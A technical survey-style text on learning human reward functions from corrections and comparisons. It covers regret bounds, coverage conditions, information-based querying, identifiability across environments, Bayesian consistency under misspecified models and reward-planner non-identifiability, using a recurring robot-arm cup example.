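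### Corrections are a biased sample of questions

The person sees only what the robot does, and she usually pushes it onto a path close to the one it planned, so her corrections are not a random sample of behaviours. If the robot always carries the cup at the same height, her corrections may never show whether height matters to her. Leaving the robot alone also counts as a choice, but it provides no evidence if every remaining candidate gives that choice the same probability.

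Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a learner that faces one task after another and receives a correction only when its behaviour falls short of the best by more than a tolerance ε. The person then shows it the best behaviour. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of weights that could be true and acts on the one at the centre. A correction reveals that her choice is better than the learner's by more than ε, although the central weights rated it no better. The learner can therefore discard the half of the ellipsoid on the wrong side of a cut through the centre, and it encloses the rest in a new, smaller ellipsoid. No cut removes the weights closest to the true ones, so the ellipsoid cannot shrink forever. For k weights between −1 and 1, with suitably scaled features, the number of corrections is at most

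2k(k + 1) ln(4√k / ε)

For two features and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound is 48. It holds for any sequence of tasks, even one an adversary has chosen, provided the true weights are in the starting set and the person never gives a wrong correction.

The learner may still not know what the person wants after the last correction. If it faces the same task every day, one demonstration teaches it what to do, and it can repeat that behaviour forever without learning which of many reward functions explains it. Amin and colleagues prove that the learner has identified the reward, to within ε, once no possible task could cause it to make another mistake. A run of days without corrections is much weaker evidence, because the tasks on those days may have been easy or familiar.

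How the person gives the correction also matters. Amin and colleagues point out that if she restarts the task, she may never reach the state where the robot went wrong, so her demonstration may be irrelevant to the mistake. They therefore have her take over from that state.

### Low training error and high regret

Developers usually test a learned reward function on comparisons held back from training, and these have the same gaps in coverage as the training data. Suppose A is the true reward function, the learner has settled on B, and 1% of the comparisons trade the features against each other. B predicts the person's answer correctly on 72.6% of held-back comparisons and A on 73.1%, a difference that a test on a thousand comparisons could miss. But if the robot then works in a kitchen where every choice is between a low path near the laptop and a high path far from it, it takes the high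 path and the person loses one unit of reward each time.

A short calculation shows how far error and regret can come apart. Suppose the training data contain each behaviour x with probability p(x), and the average squared error of the learned reward is at most ε. A single behaviour contributes p(x) times its own squared error, so the learned reward for x can be wrong by as much as √(ε/p(x)). The learner passes over the best behaviour only if it undervalues that one or overvalues another, and the two errors together must be at least as large as the reward it gives up. If the rarest behaviour has probability p_min, this gives

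regret ≤ √(2ε / p_min)

A sufficiently low error therefore guarantees low regret when the probabilities are fixed and every behaviour has a probability above zero. But for any fixed error above zero, some data distributions make a behaviour rare enough for the regret to be large. If p_min is one in a million, keeping the bound below 1 requires an average squared error below 0.0000005. If the data leave out a behaviour altogether, no training error, however low, guarantees low regret. More data of the same kind can reduce ε, but it does not change p_min.

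Optimisation makes the problem worse because the learner looks for the behaviour with the highest learned reward, which favours behaviours it overvalues. Zhu and colleagues prove that more data does not always fix this. In the cases they construct, a learner that acts on the maximum likelihood estimate loses at least 0.1 in expected reward at every sample size above 1.

An example with three options shows how. The best option is one unit better than each of the other two, and the person compares it with the second option n − 1 times and with the third once. With β = 1, she picks the third option by mistake with probability 26.9%. If she does, maximum likelihood places the third option as far above the best one as the limits on the weights allow, and the learner chooses it. The expected loss stays at about 0.27 as n grows, because the added comparisons are all between the first two options.

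Zhu and colleagues propose a remedy called pessimism, which lowers an option's estimated reward in proportion to how poorly the data determine it. If the data cover the best behaviour well enough, the loss then falls in proportion to 1/√n. They suggest that the regularisation already common in language model training partly serves this purpose.

### Coverage conditions for feedback already collected

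In offline learning, the analyst works from a fixed log. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that the analyst cannot change the choices that produced it. The useful question is then which behaviours the learner can judge from the log.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, keep every reward function that explains the answers nearly as well as the best-fitting one. Their algorithm scores each policy by its advantage over a reference behaviour, using the reward function in this set that makes the advantage smallest, and chooses the policy with the highest score. It uses the advantage because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Their analysis, unlike that of Zhu and colleagues, is not limited to rewards that are linear in known features.

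The learner is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any target policy that the data cover. To measure coverage, Zhan and colleagues take each candidate's error in the reward gap between the target and the reference, and divide it by the candidate's typical error in the gaps between pairs in the data. The coverage coefficient is the largest such ratio over all candidates. Suppose the target is the low path near the laptop and the reference is the high path far from it. If every comparison in the data trades one feature against the other, the coefficient is 1. If 1% of them do, it is 10, and if none do, it is infinite. Errors shrink only with the square root of n, so a coefficient of 10 requires a hundred times as much data as a coefficient of 1, which matches the step from 50 corrections to 5,000.

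Data can contain every step of a behaviour and still leave its reward undetermined. For example, a robot might make deliveries with two legs, driving either carefully on both or carelessly on both. If a person compares whole deliveries and prefers the careful ones, her answers don't reveal which leg she cares about. The learner therefore can't determine the reward for a delivery with a careful first leg and a careless second one, even though it has seen each part. Zhan and colleagues prove lower bounds showing that learning from comparisons of trajectories needs stronger coverage than learning from a reward observed at every step.

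*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a guarantee that depends on coverage of single states and actions, which is usually much easier to get than coverage of whole trajectories. The delivery example suggests why this can sometimes be enough. If the robot had chosen how to drive on each leg independently, some pairs of deliveries would have differed in only one leg. The paper also warns that learning may become intractable when the person's judgement of a trajectory is a nonlinear function of its parts.

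All these guarantees concern the policies the data cover. A pessimistic learner avoids behaviour it cannot evaluate from the data, including behaviour the person would have preferred.

### Choosing questions by expected information

A learner that can still ask questions can look for those on which its candidates disagree. Let P(i) be its belief in candidate i, and pᵢ the probability under that candidate that the person picks the first option. The expected information from the question is

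I = H(Σ P(i) pᵢ) − Σ P(i) H(pᵢ)

where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) measures the uncertainty of an answer. The first term is the learner's total uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the part that would remain if it knew which candidate was true, because people make mistakes.

| Feature difference | Prediction of A | Prediction of B | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
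| (1, 1) | 73.1% | 73.1% | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.11 nats |
| (3, −3) | 95.3% | 4.7% | 0.50 nats |
| (0, 0) | 50% | 50% | 0 |

A learner that picked the question with the most uncertain answer would rate the last of these as highly as the two above it, even though it could gain no information from the answer. Choosing questions by expected information avoids that mistake. It also favours wide gaps, which the person can judge more reliably.

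Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe several earlier methods that choose states or trajectories that are informative about the reward in this way. These methods can only choose among possible behaviours. As long as the laptop stays on the shelf, every path that lowers the cup may also take it farther from the laptop. In that case, no question can separate A from B until someone moves the laptop.

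### Changing the environment

Observing the same person in different environments can resolve ambiguities that no amount of data from one environment would remove. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) give the example of asking a driver to cross several kinds of terrain. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that two environments can be enough to resolve the ambiguity for a demonstrator whose probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with its value.

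The argument starts by counting unknowns. With 20 states and 5 actions, a reward for each action in each state is 100 numbers. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so a policy provides only 80 independent numbers, which leaves one free number per state. Adding a second environment with the same reward gives 100 equations in 40 unknowns, which are the values of each state in each environment. If the two environments differ enough for these equations to have essentially one solution, the reward function is identified up to an added constant. Under the same condition, this also holds if the environments differ only in their discount factors.

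The example with two paths shows how this works. Write x for the reward of the first step on the path through a minus that on the path through b, and y for the same difference at the second step. At γ = 0.9, unlimited demonstrations reveal only that

x + 0.9y = 4

The original reward function, with x = −5 and y = 10, and the shaped one, with x = 4 and y = 0, both satisfy this equation. If a second person with the same reward function discounts at γ = 0.4, her choices imply x + 0.4y = −1, and only the original function satisfies both equations.

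The two conditions must differ enough to outweigh errors in the estimates. If the second person discounts at 0.89, the correct second equation is x + 0.89y = 3.9. Estimating the right side as 3.8 would change y from 10 to 20 and x from −5 to −14. Cao and colleagues recommend checking how sensitive the system of equations is to such errors, which corresponds to looking for directions in which M is small.

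The learner must also know how the conditions differ. If it wrongly assumes that the second person discounts at 0.65 instead of 0.4, it again finds y = 20 and x = −14, and this reward function fits both sets of choices perfectly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) found that, in a toy domain with two experts, every pair of discount factors on a fine grid had a reward function that reproduced both experts' behaviour. About 40% of these functions generalised poorly to new tasks. When the learner saw the full set of experts, only the true discount factors fitted.

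Cao and colleagues' theorem is about rewards that depend only on the state and the action. If the reward also depends on the outcome, as in the gamble, an action with m possible outcomes can require m different sets of odds.

A learner that is allowed to design its own tasks can identify the reward quickly. Amin and colleagues have it offer the person a choice, in every state, between staying there and moving to a reference state with a reward of 0. The learner adds a known bonus or penalty for staying, and the person's choice shows whether the state's reward plus that amount is above or below zero. This allows a binary search in all states at once, so ten demonstrations narrow each unknown reward from a range of 2 to a range of about 0.002.

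This would be much slower with a real person, because binary search leads to questions on which she is nearly indifferent. If the gap in reward is 0.01 and she follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the learner needs about 92,000 answers to reach odds of 100 to one on whether the total is above or below zero. Few designers could build such tasks anyway. Amin and colleagues prove that a learner that can change only the task's reward, not the environment, may never learn the weights in a direction v if v·x is the same for all available options, where x lists an option's features.

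Villin and colleagues study the more realistic case of a fixed list of environments. Their learner warms up by cycling through the list to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly asks for demonstrations in whichever environment would add the most information in the directions that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. After the warm-up, the loss in the worst environment on the list falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments.

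Tests of the method used random tasks with 20 states and 5 actions, and simulated experts who follow the assumed model exactly. After 100 demonstrations from a list of ten environments, the tests measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments.

| How the learner chose environments | Loss × 100, evenly varied list | Loss × 100, unevenly varied list |
|---|---|---|
| One environment throughout | 18.2 | 24.4 |
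| Each in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| By information, after a warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| By information from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |

When the environments on the list all differed from each other by about the same amount, nearly all of the improvement came from using more than one, and choosing them actively added little. Active choice helped more when the differences were uneven, so that a reward learned in one environment carried over well to some of the others and poorly to the rest. The version without the warm-up did at least as well as the one with the guarantee, so the theory seems conservative in requiring a warm-up.

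In another experiment with 100 mazes, the learner often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that she values all the reachable squares equally.

Villin and colleagues also prove a limit on what choosing environments can achieve. For an environment outside the list, the bound on the loss has a second term that does not shrink with n. This term comes from directions in which no environment on the list provides information, and only a better list can reduce it.

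### Candidates missing from the list

Expected information depends on the candidates the learner already has. Suppose the person in the kitchen cares only about how close the cup comes to her body, while the learner considers only A and B. If two paths have the same height and the same distance from the laptop, but one brushes past her, then d = (0, 0). Both candidates predict that she is equally likely to choose either path, so the expected information is zero and a learner that follows the formula never asks her to compare them.

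Asking it by accident would not help the learner either. If she chose the path farther from her body 20 times in a row, A and B would both give each answer a probability of 1/2, and the log-odds would not change. An even split produces 20 identical answers only about once in 500,000 attempts, so a designer who compared the predictions with the answers would notice that something was wrong. Bayes' rule compares A only with B, so it is worth asking some questions at random and checking how well any candidate predicts the answers.

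## Theorems on where beliefs settle when the true reward is not a candidate

Statisticians call a posterior consistent if it concentrates in every neighbourhood of the truth. A posterior is usually consistent if the prior puts some probability close to the truth and the data can separate the truth from candidates farther away. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) compare their own theorems with Schwartz's early version of these conditions.

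The posterior probability of a group of candidates is a fraction, and each condition controls one part of it. The numerator is the probability of the observed answers under the candidates in the group, weighted by the prior, and the denominator is the same quantity for all candidates. If the data separate the group from the truth, the numerator shrinks exponentially relative to the probability of the answers under the truth. If the prior also puts probability on candidates close to the truth, the denominator does not shrink that fast, so the fraction goes to zero.

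Whether a reward function has any prior probability matters much more than how much it has. If the learner in the original cup example gives A a prior probability of one in a million, A starts 13.8 nats behind, which takes about 30 corrections to make up. No number of corrections can make up for a prior of zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the fit, and the product stays at zero.

### What can go wrong with infinitely many candidates

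A robot arm with a few weights to learn easily meets these conditions with any prior that covers all values of the weights, provided the comparisons cover every direction. When the candidates form an infinite-dimensional space, such as all possible functions, the posterior can fail to settle on the truth even though the prior includes it.

Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, studied a learner that observes whole numbers and estimates how probable each one is. Its prior is "tail-free", which roughly means that it builds a distribution through a series of independent random splits. With this prior the posterior converges to the true distribution, but it may not if the designer mixes in a single fixed distribution as an extra candidate. Because the tail-free part still converges on its own, the mixture can fail only if the extra candidate,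 which is wrong, keeps a share of the posterior forever. The extra candidate must then predict the data about as well as the whole tail-free prior does on average. This is possible because the prior includes the truth but puts very little probability near it.

This also happens outside contrived cases. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, found what they call fairly natural counterexamples in the basic problem of estimating a fixed quantity when the distribution of the measurement errors is also unknown. Some of these used the Dirichlet prior, a standard choice for unknown distributions.

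A later result is closer to reward learning. *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1998) considers a learner that predicts a number from an endless list of yes-or-no attributes. Its prior mixes functions that depend on only the first attribute, the first two, and so on. If the prior on each group is a standard bell curve, the learner finds the true function, whatever it is. If the prior on each group is flat, the learner usually fails. A designer might well choose a flat prior because it seems neutral. Learning from comparisons is a different problem, but these results are a reason not to assume that a very flexible reward model will find the true reward function just because it could represent it.

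### Berk's theorem

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that when none of the candidates is true, the posterior eventually puts all its probability, under certain conditions, on a set he called the asymptotic carrier. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, restate the result for a finite list of candidates, where the carrier consists of the candidates closest to the actual distribution of the data in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

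For two candidates, this follows from the log-odds. If P stands for the person's actual choice probabilities, then each correction changes the log-odds for A over B by an average of

D(P‖B) − D(P‖A)

When A is true, D(P‖A) is zero and the average is D(A‖B), as in the original cup example. When both candidates are wrong, the log-odds drift towards the one with the smaller divergence, and the drift can be just as steady as when one of them is true.

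The prior affects the carrier only by determining which candidates are available. The carrier also depends on the distribution of the data, and therefore on which questions the learner asks. When the true reward function is a candidate, the learner settles on it under any mix of questions that separates it from the others, but when it is missing, a different mix can lead to a different wrong candidate.

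The carrier may contain several candidates, and Berk gives an example in which the posterior never settles on any fixed division of probability among them. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point, even if the model is wrong. When the candidates are linear rewards under the Boltzmann choice model, there is usually a single closest one. If the weights can take any value and the comparisons cover every direction, the average error in predicting the answers is a bowl-shaped function of the weights, with one lowest point.

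Kleijn and van der Vaart extend the theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces and show how quickly the posterior approaches the closest candidate. The speed depends on how much prior probability lies near that candidate and on the "entropy" of the space, which measures how many small pieces it takes to cover all the candidates. Learning is slower when more pieces are needed. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2015) gives examples in which prior probability near the closest candidate is not enough by itself to make the posterior settle there.

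A false model can still lead to the right answer. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a learner fitting a curve to noisy measurements can recover the right curve even if it wrongly assumes that the errors are normally distributed. Whether something similar happens in reward learning depends on what the model gets wrong.

### The closest candidate can have higher regret

"Closest" in these theorems means closest in the answers it predicts. A designer cares about regret, and the two can point in opposite directions.

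Suppose A and B disagree about every pair of paths, each giving its preferred path an advantage of one unit. In 96 of every 100 pairs, the person agrees with A, but her preference is worth only 0.2 units. In the other 4, she agrees with B, and the gap is 10 units because A's path would carry hot coffee past her face. On the common pairs, she picks A's path 55% of the time, so the log-odds for A rise by an average of 0.1 nats. On the rare pairs, she almost always picks B's path, and the log-odds for A fall by 1 nat. The average over all pairs is

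0.96 × 0.0997 − 0.04 × 1 ≈ 0.056 nats

in favour of A, so the posterior concentrates on A. But a robot that acts on A loses an average of 0.40 units per decision, while one that acts on B loses 0.19.

This happens because a single answer can shift the log-odds by at most 1 nat here, however much the choice matters to the person. If the rare gap were 100 units instead of 10, the evidence would barely change, but the regret of acting on A would rise to 4 units per decision.

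### The cup example with a missing feature

The person from the earlier example cares only about keeping the cup away from her body. The robot's candidates are A, which values a low cup, and B, which values distance from the laptop. Each correction is a choice between two paths that differ by one unit in height, in distance from the laptop and in distance from her body. With β = 1, she picks the path farther from her body 73.1% of the time. The path farther from her body is also the lower one in 70% of the pairs and, independently of height, the one farther from the laptop in 50%.

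The person therefore picks A's preferred path with probability

0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.269 = 0.592

and B's with probability 0.5. The log-odds change by 1 nat whenever the two candidates prefer different paths, and the average change is 0.592 − 0.5 = 0.092 nats in favour of A. After 1,000 corrections, the log-odds average 92, with a standard deviation of about 22. That corresponds to odds of about 10⁴⁰ to one, and a run two standard deviations below the average still gives A odds of more than 10²⁰ to one. The person has never cared about height.

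These odds show only that A predicts her choices better than B does. To find out whether A predicts them well, we can use log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a candidate gave to the answer she chose. A lower log loss means a better prediction.

| Rule for predicting her choices | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| Distance from her body, β = 1 (the truth) | 0.582 |
| A, with β refitted to 0.37 | 0.676 |
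| A coin | 0.693 |
| A, β = 1 | 0.721 |
| B, β = 1 | 0.813 |

A predicts the person's choices less well than a coin flip would because it is overconfident. It assigns a 73% probability to her taking the path it ranks higher, but she takes that path only 59% of the time. If the designer had included a candidate under which she chooses at random, that candidate would have gained 0.028 nats on A per correction and finished about 28 nats ahead. The learner would then have concluded that her corrections mean nothing, which is also false, but it would not have started lowering the cup.

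### Checking the winner's predictions

A predictive check compares a model's predictions with what actually happens, regardless of whether other candidates do worse. In the cup example, counting the person's choices is enough. Under A, she should take A's path about 731 times in 1,000, with a standard deviation of 14. She takes it about 592 times, almost ten standard deviations too few. Even after 50 corrections, the shortfall averages about 7 choices, or a little over two standard deviations, so a designer who checked would already have some reason to doubt A.

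If the learner estimates β instead of assuming it, a low estimate is another warning sign. A fits best when β is ln(0.592/0.408), or about 0.37, far below the true value of 1. Bobu and colleagues, working with a robot arm, use a low estimate of β to detect that the learner is missing features. But someone who cares about height and often pushes carelessly would produce the same estimate, so a low β does not show whether a feature is missing or the corrections are careless.

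Refitting β also makes the original check useless. A now predicts that the person will take its path 59% of the time, which is what she does. The designer needs to check something the fit has not already matched, for example by showing her the same pairs repeatedly. If she sees each pair 20 times, the refitted model predicts she will take A's path about 12 times, with a standard deviation of 2.2. She actually takes it about 15 times on pairs where the lower path is farther from her and about 5 times on the rest, so the counts have a standard deviation of 4.7. A careless person who did care about height would produce the smaller spread of 2.2.

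Repeating questions therefore distinguishes a missing feature from carelessness, at least if the person does not remember her earlier answers. To identify the missing feature, someone still has to look at the pairs on which her answers are unexpectedly consistent and work out what they have in common.

### Two equally wrong candidates

In a variant of the example, the path farther from the laptop is also farther from her body in 70% of the pairs, still independently of height. A and B then predict the person's choices equally well, so the average change in the log-odds is zero. But they prefer different paths in 42% of the pairs, and each of those pairs moves the log-odds by 1 nat, up or down with equal probability, so the log-odds follow a random walk.

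Such a learner is usually confident, even though the evidence is balanced. After 1,000 corrections, the log-odds have a standard deviation of about 20, and the learner gives one of the candidates a probability of at least 99% in about 83% of runs. After 10,000 corrections, it does so in about 94% of runs. But the log-odds follow a random walk that always returns to zero eventually, so the learner keeps switching its favoured candidate, after longer and longer waits. The same thing happens in Berk's example without convergence, where the posterior stays on the closest candidates but never settles among them.

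An exact tie is unlikely in practice, but a near-tie looks the same for a long time. If the average change is 0.001 nats per correction, it takes about 400,000 corrections for the drift to equal one standard deviation of the random scatter. A designer who stopped earlier could easily see a very confident posterior that favored one candidate mostly by luck.

The random walk depends on the learner having to choose between A and B. If the learner could give weight to both features, it would settle on weights of about 0.33 each (at β = 1), which fit the answers better than either candidate, but it still would not learn that her body mattered.

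Bervoets and colleagues take a different approach, keeping the list of candidates but changing how the learner updates. After each observation, the new belief is

(1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian update

where γ gets smaller as data accumulate, for instance as 1/n. They prove that the learner's predictions converge to the mixture of candidates that is closest to the actual distribution. In the tied example, this learner ends up with a belief of 50% in each candidate. In the earlier example, where A was ahead, it settles at 70% for A, while the Bayesian learner reaches odds of 10⁴⁰ to one.

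Such a learner predicts better and remains visibly unsure. However, Bervoets and colleagues point out that a learner can predict well without identifying the truth. The 70% is the weight that makes the mixture fit best, not the probability that A is the person's reward function. If the person's reward function is among the candidates, the learner still finds it.

### When the posterior misses the closest candidate

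Berk's theorem and its extensions rely on conditions that may not hold. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) show this in an ordinary regression problem, where a learner predicts a number from several inputs and must also decide how many to use.

In the main experiment, only the first four inputs matter, each with a coefficient of 0.1. The learner considers models with up to 50 inputs (100 in another version) and assumes that the noise is equally large everywhere. But about half the data points have no noise, with every input and the output exactly zero, and the other half have more noise than average. One candidate has the right four coefficients and the right average noise. It is also the closest candidate to the true distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence, so a Bayesian learner ought to find it.

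Instead, the posterior moves towards models that have many inputs and predict badly, and it underestimates its own errors. With enough data the learner recovers, but this takes longer with 100 inputs to choose from than with 50. When the noise really is equal everywhere, the learner does very well and the extra inputs make no difference. The pattern suggests that with unlimited inputs the learner might never recover, though Grünwald and van Ommen do not prove this for regression.

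This happens because an average of bad candidates can have a lower log loss than the best single candidate. In the tied cup example, A and B each have a log loss of 0.721, but averaging their predictions gives 0.670, because the average is less confident where they disagree. In the regression problem, candidates with different coefficients make similar predictions when all the inputs are zero and different ones elsewhere. Their average is therefore precise at the noiseless points and vague at the noisy ones, a pattern that no single candidate can reproduce. Bayes' rule favors such an average even though the individual candidates are poor.

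A posterior can predict well by averaging bad reward functions. That is enough for someone who only wants probabilities for the next data point, but a robot needs a reward function to act on, and such a posterior may not provide a good one.

As a remedy, Grünwald and van Ommen reduce the influence of the data by raising the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

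With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the learner's beliefs never change. Their method, SafeBayes, tests each η by going through the data in order and, at each point, averaging the log losses of the individual candidates, weighted by the posterior from the earlier data. It then picks the η with the lowest total. Standard Bayesian methods would instead score the averaged prediction, which hides the problem. The two scores differ most when the posterior has not concentrated, which is why Grünwald and van Ommen describe SafeBayes as loosely a kind of predictive check.

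In the experiments with unequal noise, SafeBayes did far better than the standard posterior. It needed about twice as many data points as with equal noise, which is reasonable because half the points carried little information. When the model was correct, it did slightly worse than the standard posterior. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the unequal noise to cause problems, and say that further study is needed to learn whether similar failures occur in real data.

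A lower learning rate would not solve the problem for the robot with the missing feature. The learning rate η multiplies every change in the log-odds, so with η = 0.4 the average log-odds after 1,000 corrections would be 37 nats instead of 92, and the robot would still be almost certain of A. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in their supplementary material that SafeBayes cannot solve some problems with wrong models.

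### Learners whose actions produce their own data

So far, the mix of comparisons has stayed the same. But a robot that acts on what it has learned changes the situations in which the person corrects it, and this can change which wrong candidate is closest.

Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) analyse this feedback loop in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*. Economists use misspecified models for cases like a firm that estimates demand while ignoring its competitors' prices. The paper proves that, in the long run, the learner's beliefs concentrate on candidates that are close to the best fit for the data its past actions have produced. The best fit depends on how often the learner has taken each action. As those frequencies change, the best-fitting candidates can change too, so beliefs may never settle.

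In their simplest example, a learner has two actions. An event happens with probability 3/4 after the first action and 1/4 after the second, but the learner thinks its action has no effect. The first action gives a reward of 1 if the event does not happen, and the second gives a reward of 1 if it does. After taking the first action many times, the learner has seen the event often, so it switches to the second. The event then becomes rare, and the learner switches back. It never settles on an action, but in the long run it takes each one half the time and believes that the event has a probability of 1/2. It expects an average reward of 1/2 per round but gets 1/4.

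In another example, the learner has three actions and again ignores their effect. Its policy leads it from each action to the next in a cycle. Not even the frequencies of its actions converge, and its beliefs cycle with them forever. Each new action changes the overall frequencies less than the one before, so each cycle takes longer than the last. Esponda and colleagues assume this policy instead of deriving it from payoffs, so the example shows that endless cycles are possible but not how common they are.

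The cup robot can get into a similar loop. Suppose the person leans in to watch the cup, so that whichever path the robot starts along comes one unit closer to her body than the alternative. If the robot favours A, it starts along the low path, and she pushes it to the high one 73.1% of the time, which counts as evidence for B. Once the robot favours B, her pushes count as evidence for A. The log-odds hover around zero, and the robot's belief in A is between 12% and 88% about 90% of the time, so it remains unsure however long the process continues.

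If the person leans back instead, the path the robot starts along is always the one farther from her body, so she usually doesn't correct it. The robot treats the lack of correction as evidence for whatever it already believed. From an even start, it becomes certain of A in half of all runs and of B in the other half, depending on the first few corrections. Once one candidate is 5 nats ahead, the chance that the other ever catches up is about 0.7%. Two identical robots working with the same person could therefore become certain of different candidates without learning anything about her wishes. This certainty also affects whether a learner will continue to defer to the person.

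### Would a larger hypothesis space solve the problem?

Adding candidates until the true reward function is among them works well if someone knows what is missing. Suppose the designer gives the cup robot a sensor for distance from her body and adds the correct candidate with a prior probability of one in a million. In the example where A led B, the new candidate gains an average of 0.139 nats per correction on A, so it needs about 100 corrections to make up for its low prior. The robot can use its old corrections for this if it kept records from which it can calculate the distance.

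A learner can also consider a very large number of candidates. If any subset of 1,000 features might matter and all subsets are equally likely, the learner needs 693 nats of evidence to overcome the true subset's low prior probability. At 0.139 nats per correction, this takes about 5,000 corrections, which is a lot for one person with a robot arm but very few for a company collecting comparisons online.

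Separating the true candidate from confounded ones is harder, and a larger space contains more confounded ones. If the lower path is closer to her body in 2% of pairs instead of 30%, the rate falls from 0.139 to about 0.009 nats. A space of every possible reward function also brings back the shaped and redistributed versions, which even unlimited feedback may not rule out.

Enlarging the space of reward functions also does not correct the learner's other false assumptions. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, the learner's candidates included the right coefficients, and it was wrong only about the noise. Giving it more inputs to choose from made it slower to recover.

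If the true reward function is still missing after the expansion, the new closest candidate will predict the answers at least as well as the old one did, but it can have higher regret. In the hot coffee example, a learner whose only candidate was B would lose 0.19 units per decision. Adding A would help it predict the person's choices better, but its loss would rise to 0.40 units.

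## Theorems and tests on errors in the model of the person

A learner can have the true reward function among its candidates and still reject it, because a person's answers depend on how she chooses as well as on what she wants. In the original cup example, suppose B is true, so the person wants the cup far from the laptop, but the arm is so heavy that she often fails to lift it. The weight of the arm adds 2 to the log-odds that she settles on the low path, and her wish to avoid the laptop subtracts 1, so she settles on the low path 73.1% of the time, as often as a person with reward A would. A learner whose model of the person leaves out the weight becomes certain of A as quickly as it would if A were true.

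The predictive checks that can expose a missing feature find nothing wrong here, because A predicts her choices perfectly.

### Behaviour fixes only a pair

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, explain behaviour by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, mistakes included. The Boltzmann choice model is one planner, and Knox and colleagues' model of people who judge by regret leads to another. Someone who takes the low path 73.1% of the time may want the cup low and choose by the Boltzmann model. She may instead want it high and usually choose the worse path, or she may want nothing and act from habit. All three pairs of reward function and planner assign the same probability to everything she does, so no amount of watching her can distinguish them.

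According to Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Armstrong and Mindermann show that a learner cannot infer both a person's reward function and her planner from a single data set by preferring the simplest pair. A pair's simplicity can be measured by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it. Any pair that reproduces the person's behaviour also gives a program for that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest such program. But adding a few lines to that shortest program turns it into a pair. For someone who always does the same thing in the same situation, the reward can be 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. This pair is almost as short as any pair can be, and it implies that she never makes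 a mistake.

Reversing a pair of planner and reward function takes even less code. Adding a minus sign to each leaves the behaviour unchanged, so simplicity hardly distinguishes a person's wishes from their opposite. The true pair has to specify separately what she wants and where she goes wrong, which takes more information than her behaviour contains. This argument ignores differences of a few lines of code, so it doesn't prove that a simpler pair always exists, but it gives no reason to expect the true pair to be the simplest.

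### Do modest assumptions about people suffice?

We work out what other people want all the time, which suggests that a few modest assumptions could be enough to do so. If we assume that people pick better options more often than worse ones, we can rule out the reversed planner. Assuming that they care about a few features of the outcome also rules out a reward for "whatever she does", which leaves only one explanation of the 73.1%.

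However, the person with the heavy arm violates the first assumption, and nothing in her choices reveals it. A learner that makes this assumption will reach an answer whether or not the assumption is true, so someone has to justify it with evidence other than her choices, such as how much the arm weighs. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), recounts two results consistent with this. Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from demonstrations on many similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Chan, Critch and Dragan found in 2021 that a learner that knows the type of irrationality can infer the reward better from an irrational person than from a perfect expert. The objection therefore seems right that assumptions about people can be enough, but they have to be correct and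 fairly specific.

### Attention and defaults in comparison data

The same problem arises when people compare two options. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, starts from the observation that a near-even split of answers can mean two things. The options may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that is hard to notice, like a subtle error in a fluent answer. Xing's model for a single pair is

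log-odds = default + attention × reward difference

The reward difference is what the person would report after considering everything relevant. Attention is a number of zero or more that acts like β but can change from one question to the next. The default is a pull towards one option for other reasons, such as its position on the screen. Rearranging the formula gives

default = log-odds − attention × reward difference

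so if defaults are free, any reward difference and any level of attention fit the data. If a person picks the low path 73.1% of the time, the log-odds are 1, and all of the following fit.

| Reward difference | Attention | Default | What is going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | She mildly prefers the low path |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | She would strongly prefer it, but barely notices the difference |
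| 0 | 1 | 1 | She has no preference, only a habit |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | She prefers the high path, but the arm is heavy |

The formula works separately for every pair, so any candidate reward function fits any set of comparison probabilities. Xing points out that a Bayesian prior, a larger neural network or more answers of the same kind cannot solve this problem alone.

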